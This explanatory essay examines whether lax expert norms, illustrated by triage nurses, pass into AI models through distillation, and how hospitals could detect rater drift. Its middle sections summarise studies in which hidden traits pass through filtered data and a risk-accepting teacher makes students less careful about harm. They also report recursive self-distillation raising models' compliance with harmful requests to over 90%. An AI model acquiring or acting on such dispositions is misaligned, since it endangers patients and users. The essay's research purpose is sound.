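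Dang and colleagues do not claim that this happened. With larger models, the habit still passed to the student even though the filter kept most of the data, so the transfer doesn't require heavy filtering. They could not identify what carried the habit. The plans that passed the filter were more cautious than the control teacher's, so a student that only copied the visible actions should have become more careful.

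Other work shows that selecting training examples can be enough to give a model a trait. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started from an ordinary dataset of paired preferred and rejected answers. They scored each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to reply in Spanish, raised a model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. None of these pairs contained Spanish, but a model trained on them answered in Spanish. They attribute this to tiny correlations between almost every example and almost every trait, which add up when thousands of them point in the same direction.

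This worked when the student and the model that chose the pairs belonged to different model families. A senior nurse who decides which of her colleagues' records are good enough for training is also selecting examples, which raises the question of whether people can have a similar effect. Her selection would be much cruder than a calculation over every pair, though, and Aden-Ali and colleagues did not test human selectors.

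### Transfer between model families

Several attempts to pass traits between unrelated models have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number sequences from an OLMo teacher did not increase a Qwen student's preference for cats, dogs or tigers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, no better than its control.

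Results from late 2026 suggest the limit is less strict. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of experiments with small models and found some transfer between every combination they tried, including models that shared neither starting weights, training text nor design. Transfer between different models was much weaker, however. When teacher and student both came from one Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

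On-policy distillation transferred traits between different models more easily. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But a teacher with this preference gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in texts that never mention bears, and the student can learn from that directly. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal in one such pair, almost none of the preference passed. A developer who filters the text but trains on the teacher's probabilities therefore leaves part of the trait in the training signal.

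The evidence from the agents is weaker. Three Qwen students trained by a Llama teacher had an average destructive rate of 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three had a rate of only 3.6%.

#### Teachers that accept harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) come closest to testing a hardened norm. They trained two teachers from the same Qwen model, one to accept risks to people in pursuit of its goals and one to avoid them. They then tested both on management decisions in which an agent must either advance its objective or avoid a stated risk of harm. The risk-accepting teacher avoided harm 25% of the time and the risk-avoiding teacher 56%.

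Both teachers then answered the same questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, none of which concerned safety, and used them to train students based on three other models. Students based on Granite, an IBM model, avoided harm in 28% of the decisions if their teacher was the lenient one and in 52% if it was the strict one. This gap of 24 percentage points is about three quarters of the gap between the teachers. For students based on an older and smaller Qwen model, the proportion was almost nine tenths.

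The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training, the gap between the Granite students fell from 23 points to under 10. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. Later training on safety preferences made the students more careful, but those taught by the lenient teacher remained less careful than those taught by the unmodified model.

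These two students had the largest gaps. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and Granite students hardly differed at all. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests also showed no consistent relation to their teachers'. Even so, the result shows that a general attitude to risk can pass between unrelated models through answers with nothing wrong in them.

### From experts to teachers

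Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning gives no reason to think that people transmit habits to models in this way. Their theorem requires the teacher and student to share starting weights, which a nurse and a language model do not. If the hospital trains a model on its nurses' discharge letters and leaves out the triage records, the theorem doesn't imply that the model will learn the threshold of 7.

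The Granite students leave some doubt, because their teachers' attitude must have been present in the words in a form that an unrelated model could learn. A lenient nurse's letters might differ from a strict nurse's in similar ways. But the two teachers were copies of one model, trained in opposite directions and otherwise alike, while two nurses also differ in schooling, specialty, mood and punctuation. These differences could easily hide a faint trace of leniency. Researchers could test this by training models on the discharge letters of strict and lenient nurses and comparing how the models handle risk.

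The hidden route matters in practice when developers use a model tuned on experts to train another model. They often distil between models of the same family, where the effect is strongest. The hospital's engineers could delete every mention of triage from the training data and still pass on some of what the large model learned from senior staff.

A general tolerance of risk is more likely to pass this way than the threshold itself, which only matters for patients who score 5 or 6. Habits that depend on a condition seem harder to transmit. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that matched its probabilities on 90,000 lists of numbers answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists and reached at most 17%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*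 (2026) also found that students inherited little of a triggered refusal from the teacher's text, but substantially more from its probabilities. In on-policy distillation, according to *ErrOPD* (2026), an error in a decision that the student makes often can pass at once, and a rare error may still pass, but later.

Testing the large model for laxity before using it as a teacher would help, but it wouldn't show how much of its laxity the small model will inherit. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents expressed the preference.

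Changing the teacher looks more promising than cleaning its answers. The engineers could train a second copy of the large model on examples from nurses who follow the protocol, then use it to score what the small model writes. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) supports this kind of scoring, which is called on-policy distillation. It made a model safer when the teacher was a different model whose pre-training emphasised safety, whereas training on the teacher's own text sometimes worked less well than ordinary safety training.

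## What happens over several generations of learners

The hospital's small model will handle thousands of patients, and its decisions may go into the records that train its successor. A junior nurse who picks up a threshold of 7 may be training other juniors in a few years. Once learners teach the next generation, a small departure from the protocol could fade, stabilize or grow.

### A simple model

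As an illustration, suppose each generation takes on a fixed share of its teachers' departure and adds a little of its own:

next departure = pass-through × present departure + new drift

If the pass-through is below 1, the departure settles where each handover loses as much as the new drift adds:

settled departure = new drift ÷ (1 − pass-through)

With a pass-through of 0.09, the figure from the draft of the Dallas police study, the departure settles at about 1.1 times the new drift each generation adds. With 0.9, it settles at 10 times that drift, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. The table starts from the seniors' departure of 2 points and adds 0.1 points of new drift per generation.

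| Pass-through | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.00 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.30 | 3.83 | 6.78 | no limit |

In the bottom row, the threshold passes 10, the top of the severity scale, in the eighth generation, so the system would no longer escalate anyone. In the first two rows, the seniors' 2 points don't affect where the departure settles.

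The figures for people and machines measure different things, so they don't show that a norm builds up nine times as far in machines. The Dallas figure covers only differences between trainers and comes from force used on real calls over several years. Researchers usually measure pass-through in models against the original model's behaviour, as a share of test answers, straight after training. A nurse may also develop new drift over years of uneventful shifts, while a model with fixed parameters drifts only when someone trains it again.

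### Chains that return to the learners' assumptions

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies *iterated learning*, in which each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the results, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

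Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share a prior, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges on its prior probability, whatever the first teacher did. The first teacher's data enter the chain once, but the prior has an effect at every step. (The proof needs every hypothesis to be reachable from every other, so that the chain can't get stuck.)

Suppose nurses are either lenient and let 80% of patients with a 6 wait, or strict and let 20% wait. Each learner starts by assuming a 10% chance that its teacher is lenient, watches the teacher handle one such patient, and then teaches the next learner. If the first teacher is lenient, the first learner has a 25% chance of being lenient, the second 13% and the third 10%. If each learner instead watches its teacher handle ten such patients, the chance is 93% for the first learner and still 50% for the tenth, but it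 eventually falls to 10% as well.

This is the same as the simple model, except that the departure is measured from the prior instead of the protocol. The pass-through is 0.17 with one patient and 0.92 with ten. With more data, the chain returns to the prior more slowly, but it still ends there.

The result is different if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. Seeing one patient wait raises the probability of leniency only to 31%, so the first learner is already strict, as are all later ones. With a prior of 90% for leniency, the chain would become lenient just as fast. Griffiths and Kalish found that chains of such learners still favour hypotheses with a high prior, but the result also depends on how noisy the data are and how much the hypotheses overlap.

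If the hospital starts every new model from a fresh copy of the same base model, the base model's earlier training acts as the prior. The theory then predicts that the seniors' habits will fade towards what the base model would do by itself. This is reassuring if the base model follows triage protocols. But if it has absorbed a profession's relaxed everyday practice from its pre-training text, strict habits will fade too, and a chain that began with the most careful nurses will end up relaxed.

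In theory, a developer could preserve the first teacher's influence by training each generation slightly longer than the last, as Chazelle and Wang (2016) showed in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. But neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out, and a chain of them may degenerate instead of settling on the prior.

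### When a chain exaggerates a bias

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assumed that each learner chooses the most probable hypothesis, and proved that after enough generations the chain settles on a single hypothesis that the prior favours, so a slight initial preference can become a certainty.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-4 and three other models a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. Each model guessed a rule from its predecessor's examples, then wrote examples for the next. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models became more confident that the screen was an object that leaves the light off. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, five of six versions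 of this hint made the models nearly certain.

The models also invented acronyms and tended to choose common words. In one chain, 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, and the share eventually rose to about 94%. When the researchers passed on only the rarer acronyms, the share ended at 25%.

In these two tests, the models read their predecessors' examples in a prompt without being retrained. Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 over several rounds with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another model judged which answers were most helpful. The answers kept getting longer, although nobody had asked for length. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth.

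Selection between generations can therefore restrain a bias if someone has noticed it. But a judge selecting for helpful triage advice might reward reassurance round after round, just as this one rewarded length.

### Model collapse

A chain can also lose good habits without any lenient teacher. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data, and rare things tend to disappear first. If 1% of triage notes contain a warning, a sample of 100 notes has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learned only from a sample without it would never write the warning, and later models couldn't recover it from that model's notes. Rare shortcuts can disappear in the same way, so collapse doesn't always make a standard laxer.

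Improvement in early generations can reverse later. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, put two language models through ten generations of training on their own text, restarting from the base model each time. They measured how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of each generation's text that scored best on tests such as question answering prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not. A hospital that checked only the first three generations of its models might see improvement and miss a later decline.

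Researchers mainly disagree about whether keeping the original data prevents collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when model-made data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later result in which collapse persisted even when the two were mixed, and suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse, since Guo and colleagues note that researchers have used eight definitions.

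Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculated how far a mixed chain can drift. In each round, the training data gain *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model. If training never shifts a bias by more than δ from its level in the data, the total amplification stays within:

(m + k) ÷ m × δ

This matches the settled departure in the simple model if the pass-through equals the share of new data made by the model. Suppose the nurses leave 80% of patients with a 6 waiting, and each round of training adds at most 1 percentage point. If the model makes nine of every ten new records, the share of these patients left waiting can rise to 90%. If it makes half of the records, that share can rise only to 82%.

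The bound is useless for a model that always takes the most likely action, because the first round of training raises the share from 80% to 100%. Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with generated text fit this. Toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, but models that sampled their words were much more stable than models that searched for the most likely text.

The formula measures drift from the human data, which is a problem when those data contain a hardened norm. The seniors let 80% of patients wait, although the protocol would let none wait. Adding their records in every round helps prevent model collapse, but it also keeps the model near that 80%. The remedy therefore helps to preserve a hardened norm if the demonstrators share one.

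### Traits followed over many rounds

In the closest test of the simple model, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*) gave a Qwen model a harmless trait, a preference for owls, and passed it down ten generations through lists of numbers. Every student started from a fresh copy of the base model. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model never did.

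The preference faded, as the theory predicts, but far more slowly than the first step suggested. If every step had kept 55.6% of the preference, as the first did, only about 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by the tenth generation. The share kept at each step averaged 86% over the first five generations and 93% over the next five. A single round of distillation may therefore be a poor guide to how long a habit lasts. The first step was also unusual because the teacher had learned from text about owls, while every student learned from numbers.

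Vo and colleagues followed only three such chains, and chose two of them because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. They can't tell whether the preference would eventually disappear. When they removed the standard instructions from the prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still leaned towards the original teacher's, so a habit can apparently survive in a model whose answers don't show it.

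Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and general misalignment. When they restarted from the original model in each round and trained it to imitate its predecessor's text, the traits usually faded or held steady. With enough data, one trait lasted 20 rounds without growing. In the experiments that used documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials.

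Growth was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated one case of growing superstition ten times with different random choices, and the growth never recurred. Growth in flattery recurred in five of ten repeats. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and the superstitious one ended up writing little except lucky emojis. Hospital staff would notice output like that, but they might not notice a threshold that stayed at 7 for 20 rounds.

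### Continuing from the last model

Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO and continued training the latest model in each round. They always treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Starting each round from the original model instead mostly removed the effect. The experiment therefore had a built-in push in one direction, whereas real users don't always prefer the newest model. But users may well keep rewarding flattery, or a triage system that rarely tells them to go to hospital.

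In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), bad behaviour grew even though the first teacher did not behave badly. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains an extra remark, and the student learns to answer as though its own prompt contained it too. The student, with its updated weights, then becomes the next teacher.

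The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely, and added the remark "Excellent". After repeated rounds, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. "I like Owls" also caused large increases, but "Do not help with my request" did not. When a simulated user praised Qwen3's refusals, its compliance reached 64%.

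Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on that change, much as the engineers compared each damaged seal with the previous one. Each round may add only a little drift, but nothing returns the model to where it started.

These figures were taken when compliance peaked during training, excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. Harmless requests caused the problem when the researchers picked them with a special search, but not when they were chosen at random. Larger Qwen3 models were affected more, up to the largest tested (32 billion parameters).

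Both experiments suggest that a hospital should worry more about updating last month's triage model every month than about training a new one from the same base each time. A theoretical paper, *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026), also finds that when every student starts from the same state, reliability and safety approach a fixed level, though not necessarily a safe one.

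### When people learn from the model

Taori and Hashimoto's limit assumes that the people who supply new examples never change. Roe and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal that models influence their users' beliefs, which then enter the training data of later models. Junior nurses who learn triage beside a system that escalates at 7 may start escalating at 7 too. Their records would count as human data but would partly reproduce the model's behavior, so less of the data would be independent than it appeared. To get independent records, the hospital would need nurses who had not learned triage from the system.

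## Detecting hardened norms in experts and their labels

Nurses who learned triage without the AI system can still share a hardened norm, and the hospital would want to find it before training a model on their decisions or ratings. Measuring agreement among the nurses won't reveal a norm they all share.

### Why agreement proves so little

Suppose ten nurses judge the same patient, who has a score of 6. If all ten would let him wait, they agree perfectly, whether they are calibrated or hardened. If two of them are replaced by stricter nurses who would not let him wait, the share of pairs who agree drops from 100% to 64%. A manager who watched only that figure would think the labels had got worse, even if only the two strict nurses were right.

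Comparing raters with an answer key is better, but correlation is the wrong way to do it because it measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A rater who scored every child as ten points less troubled than the key would still have a correlation of 1. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports on 315 practitioners who rated children's difficulties at home, at school and elsewhere. On every scale, their ratings of test cases had an average correlation of at least 0.91 with the reference ratings, and this was still true of the 193 with results three years later. This suggests that the practitioners had not become confused, but they could all have become more lenient.

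An average over a whole project can also hide a change. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement for the whole project was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call "excellent". But it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

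Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software. But students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been sitting together and talking, in which case the 0.98 would be weak evidence of independent judgement.

### Anchor items and hidden repeats

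An *anchor item* is a fixed case that raters judge again at intervals, to show whether their judgments have changed. The hospital could write up the cases of 100 patients who scored 5 or 6 and slip these into its nurses' rating work in January and again in June.

Suppose a nurse changes her answer on 15 of the 100 cases. If 8 answers moved from "call the doctor" to "wait" and 7 moved the other way, she is inconsistent but no more tolerant than before. If 12 moved towards waiting and only 3 towards calling, she has probably become more tolerant. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 12 or more would move towards waiting less than 2% of the time.

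*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether people who compare chatbot answers repeat their own earlier choices, because two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. It models an annotator who either considers a pair of answers properly or picks one at random. If a nurse considers 80% of pairs properly and always reaches the same view when she does, her choices on repeated pairs will match 82% of the time. A nurse who carefully applies a hardened norm will make the same choice every time. Repeating pairs after an hour therefore catches carelessness, but a change in the nurse's standard can only be detected by repeating them months later.

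Anchors work best when they are borderline cases, since both strict and lenient nurses would call the doctor for a 9. The hospital also needs enough anchors that nurses don't recognise a case and repeat their old answer from memory. It should spread them across the day so tiredness at the end of a shift doesn't look like a lasting change.

The surrounding cases should stay similar too, because in Levari's experiments people judged borderline cases differently when clear ones became rarer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether uses of "rather than" in research papers were annoying. Their second batch came mostly from recent papers but included some older ones to keep the surrounding cases similar.

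#### Choosing old cases to rate again

Testing organisations often have current raters rescore old answers. The organisations may choose equal numbers of answers at each original score, which can make scoring standards seem to have drifted when they haven't.

Suppose one patient in ten needs a doctor urgently, and nurses judge one patient in ten wrongly, at random, with an error rate that never changes. They will call the doctor for 18 of every 100 patients, and half of those calls will be false alarms. The hospital picks 50 patients they called about and 50 they left waiting, and shows all 100 to the nurses again. This time they call the doctor for only 30. The number falls from 50 because the nurses correct most of their old false alarms, but the drop could be mistaken for the nurses becoming much more lenient. If the hospital had picked cases in their natural proportions, the nurses would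 have called the doctor for about 18 both times.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem under tens of thousands of conditions. When the sample had equal numbers of answers from each original score, the usual tests very often reported drift that had not happened. They were reliable only when the sample had the same proportions as the original scores. Their remedy is to have a second rater also score some answers on the first occasion. Analysts then take answers with the same original score and compare the later rescores with the second rater's scores. This worked for every sampling method, although small shifts were harder to detect with 50 answers than with several hundred.

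Anchors can't reveal a change that happened before the hospital began using them, but old records can help. If the hospital has ten-year-old triage notes, its current nurses can judge those patients from the notes, and the hospital can compare their answers with the original decisions. The earlier nurses also saw the patients, though, so some differences will come from what the notes leave out.

### The many-facet Rasch model

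Testing organisations use a statistical model to separate a harsh rater from a hard question. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, sets out several versions. One of them gives the odds that an answer receives a score of k and not the score just below it:

ln[P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)] = 1.7 × (θ_j − β_i − β_rt − d_k)

Here θ_j is the ability of person *j*, β_i is the difficulty of item *i*, and β_rt is the severity of rater *r* at time *t*. The term d_k is the extra difficulty of reaching score *k*, and 1.7 is a scaling constant.

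Suppose two nurses, Anna and Ben, rate whether a chatbot's advice to patients is acceptable. With only two possible ratings, and leaving out the constant, the formula becomes:

log-odds of acceptance = chatbot's ability − case difficulty − nurse's severity

The chatbot's ability is 1. A routine case has a difficulty of 0, and a hard case has a difficulty of 1. Both nurses have a severity of 0 in January, but by June Anna's has fallen to −1.

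| Share of answers accepted | Anna, January | Anna, June | Ben, January | Ben, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine case | 73% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard case | 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |

Anna's odds of accepting an answer have grown by a factor of about 2.7 on both cases. Ben's have not changed, so a change in the cases or the chatbot cannot explain Anna's increase. If the hard case had become easier, perhaps because the hospital had published new guidance on it, both nurses would have accepted more answers to that case but not to the routine one.

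If Ben's severity also falls to −1, his June column becomes the same as Anna's, and the table is the same as if the chatbot's ability had risen from 1 to 2 instead. The formula contains only the difference between ability and severity, so we can't distinguish a better chatbot from more lenient nurses by collecting more ratings of new answers. Anchor items solve this because an answer the chatbot wrote in January can't have improved by June. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes the same problem in statewide school tests, where a change in the raters can look like a change in the questions. The remedy was to rescore the first year's test.

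Uto tested the model on 134 student essays, which ten raters scored over four days, each rater in a different random order. Most raters were stable, but one rater's severity fell from 0.44 on the first day to −0.02 on the third, enough to roughly double an essay's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores. Uto had told another rater to become harsher each day, and the model detected the change, with that rater's estimated severity rising from −1.19 to 0.32.

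Uto's own version assumes that a rater's severity today is close to yesterday's. This made the estimates more accurate when each rater had scored few essays. But when the analyst assumed in advance that raters hardly change, the model smoothed out real changes in severity.

### Drift over hours and weeks

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy images they correctly judged normal, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

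The original study supports a narrower claim. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared 197 reading assessments done at different times of day, apparently by different people. The comparison adjusted for experience but didn't track how each radiologist's readings changed over a morning. The late-morning readers also raised more false alarms and found about as many cancers, whereas a radiologist with a hardened norm would raise fewer alarms.

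Studies of routine screening conflict. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings in Norway and found that radiologists made fewer correct flags and fewer false ones further into a batch. But RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study in which the odds of calling a woman back rose with every hour of the day.

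Mou and colleagues also looked at 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats and trucks. Eighteen of them (0.7%) were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session, while chance would produce only one or two such drops among 2,571 people with a steady accuracy of 95%. Nine of the eighteen had passed the attention checks. One worker, who passed nine checks out of ten, dropped to about 15% accuracy for a stretch and then recovered. So attention checks miss some lapses of attention, and they aren't designed to catch a changed standard.

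The Setswana annotators showed another possible sign of fatigue. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But identical labels also follow each other by chance, which weakens the evidence. Given the final mix of labels, a careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would average runs of about 1.6. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore explain part of the rise.

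These studies measured people over hours or weeks, and they mostly show tiredness and wandering attention. They don't show values loosening over years. One way to tell fatigue from a hardened norm is to test people again after a holiday, which should relieve fatigue but leave a hardened norm in place.

### Drift over years

Longer records exist for people who mark school tests. Measurement Inc., which scores such tests, describes research on how raters changed from one round of testing to the next. Raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly harsher in some respects and moderately more lenient in others. The total effect on a student was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. The small effect is reassuring about trained, regularly supervised raters, but marking essays with a familiar rubric involves little of the danger, distress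 or pressure that could harden a nurse.

No published study appears to have given content moderators or AI safety raters the same test cases over several years. Such a study would be more relevant to AI training, because these raters see disturbing material every day and their labels help determine what a model refuses. Mou and colleagues cite work in which people's judgements of abusive language shifted between labelling sessions, but a shift like that could reverse by the next session.

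### Comparing the pool with outsiders

To detect a shift that all its nurses share, the hospital needs a reference standard from outside the group.

#### Newcomers

Nurses in their first weeks haven't worked long enough for their norms to harden on the job. If they escalate at 5 and senior nurses escalate at 7, the hospital knows to examine that threshold, but not which group is right. It has to ask the new nurses early, before they get used to the place, as the clinician in Dixon-Woods's interviews got used to the transfusion process.

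Newcomers also know less, so they may call the doctor more often because they are less skilled rather than because they are stricter. If the hospital has cases with known answers, it can check which explanation is right using Lyu's two measures, sensitivity and criterion.

When newcomers agree with seniors, the seniors may still be wrong, because the same profession trained both groups. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found that specialists and trainees missed fractures and other problems at similar rates. This is evidence against a large difference in the two groups' tolerance for missed findings, but comparing them can't reveal a habit they share.

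*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* found no effect of years of experience on accuracy among 21 radiologists who regularly read mammograms. Radiologists who received feedback had 37% higher odds of correctly clearing a healthy image. With so few radiologists, the study could have missed a modest effect of experience.

#### Other institutions

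Experienced nurses at another hospital have the skill that newcomers lack. The two hospitals could exchange case notes with the decisions removed, so that both groups judge the same patients. Such an exchange would have given the Basel study a more independent panel.

A difference between the hospitals doesn't prove hardening, because their usual patients may differ. Exchanging notes also can't reveal a norm that has loosened across the whole profession.

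#### Written rules

A written protocol stays the same while the nurses change, and comparing decisions with it takes little effort. But it may have been too cautious from the start, and it covers only what its writers thought of. If the seniors sit on the committee that revises it, they may also raise the official threshold to 7, which would close the gap between decisions and the protocol without making any patient safer.

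Pre-scored cases have the same weakness. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* explains that having two raters score the same answer measures consistency, while answers that experts have scored in advance provide an external reference for accuracy. But that reference is only as strict as the experts who set it, so if the hospital's seniors write the answer key, nurses who let patients with a 6 wait will get full marks.

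#### Patients and families

Patients and their families don't share the staff's habits, and they see things that nobody writes down. In *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, Wiig, Calderwood and O'Hara (2024) argue that hospitals should treat patients' and families' concerns as safety information. Staff at Morecambe Bay, an English hospital trust that was the subject of a public inquiry, often told families who complained about maternity care that theirs was an isolated case. Wiig and colleagues think that repeated small failures, such as a lack of dignity and respect, could have warned the trust of more serious ones.

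They also describe Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021. Her family had repeatedly said she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care earlier. Under the rule, families and staff who are worried about a patient can ask for a rapid review by a critical care team. In the triage example, a patient with a 6 could challenge the nurse's threshold while there was still time to help him.

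Wiig and colleagues' paper is an opinion piece and, like other accounts that start from disasters, can't be used to estimate how often rude or neglectful wards are otherwise safe. They do cite studies in which online patient ratings were associated with death, infection and readmission rates. But patients can't usually tell that a nurse has skipped a check, and people who expect poor care may not complain about it. Staff may also give patients' accounts less weight than professionals' accounts.

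### What outcomes can settle

The most direct way to tell calibration from a hardened norm is to check outcomes. On the earlier assumption that a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless call, the seniors are right to let patients with a 6 wait if fewer than about 2% become emergencies. If the hospital followed 150 such patients and none became an emergency, it could be fairly confident that the risk was below 2%, because at a risk of 2%, a group that size would have at least one emergency about 95% of the time.

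That would establish the risk only for the patients the nurses chose to leave waiting, who may be the healthier ones. Any who got worse might have done so even with a doctor present. If patients don't choose their nurse, the hospital can avoid both problems by comparing everyone who scored 6 when a lenient nurse was on duty with everyone who scored 6 when a strict one was, at similar times of day. Adger and colleagues compared recruits with different trainers in a similar way. If the lenient nurses' patients do just as well, the strict nurses' extra calls are probably needless. If they do worse, the lenient nurses' confidence is misplaced, even if their reasons are sincere.

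This comparison is slow when harms are rare. Suppose 1% of patients come to serious harm under strict nurses and 2% under lenient ones. The hospital would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If ten patients a day score 6, that would take 15 months. If the risks were 0.1% and 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 in each group, which would take nearly 13 years, and many of the nurses would have left by then. Several hospitals could gather enough data sooner by pooling their records, as long as they all recorded what happened to patients after they left the emergency department.

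Some wrongs don't appear in outcome data however many patients a hospital follows. When a student performs a pelvic examination on an anaesthetised woman without her permission, it usually causes no injury, and she may never find out and so never complain. Her medical record will look the same as if the student had asked her. The hospital could instead check whether students obtained consent, and ask women in general whether they would want to be asked.

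## Detecting inherited norms in a trained model

A hospital can't always check the demonstrators first. It may buy a triage model from a company that won't say whose decisions the model learned from, or it may start to worry only after its own model is in use. The hospital can find out whether the model is lax by comparing its answers on test cases with the protocol. The most direct way to find out whether the laxity came from the demonstrators is to train new models.

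### An experiment with matched demonstrators

The hospital could write up the cases of 5,000 past patients, leaving out the decisions, and have its senior nurses, its newest nurses, and experienced nurses from a different hospital each judge all of them. It would then train several copies of one base model on each group's decisions, with the examples in a different random order for each copy. Every trained model would judge the same new vignettes. Most would concern triage, and the rest would cover allergy checks and other tasks absent from the training data, to check whether a relaxed standard spreads to them.

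Ordinary records wouldn't work as well, because seniors and juniors may see different patients. When all the groups judge the same notes, a difference between the trained models must come from the nurses or from chance.

To measure how much results vary by chance, the hospital could split the seniors at random into two halves, train models on each half, and compare them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences for animals shifted during fine-tuning even when nobody had put a preference into the data, and that the strongest initial preferences fluctuated most.

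#### How many vignettes

Suppose that, over a realistic mix of patients, the models trained on new nurses escalate 20% of cases and those trained on seniors escalate 14%. For a test with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of vignettes each model needs is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 610

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The vignettes must be independent, so sixteen versions of one patient don't count as sixteen cases.

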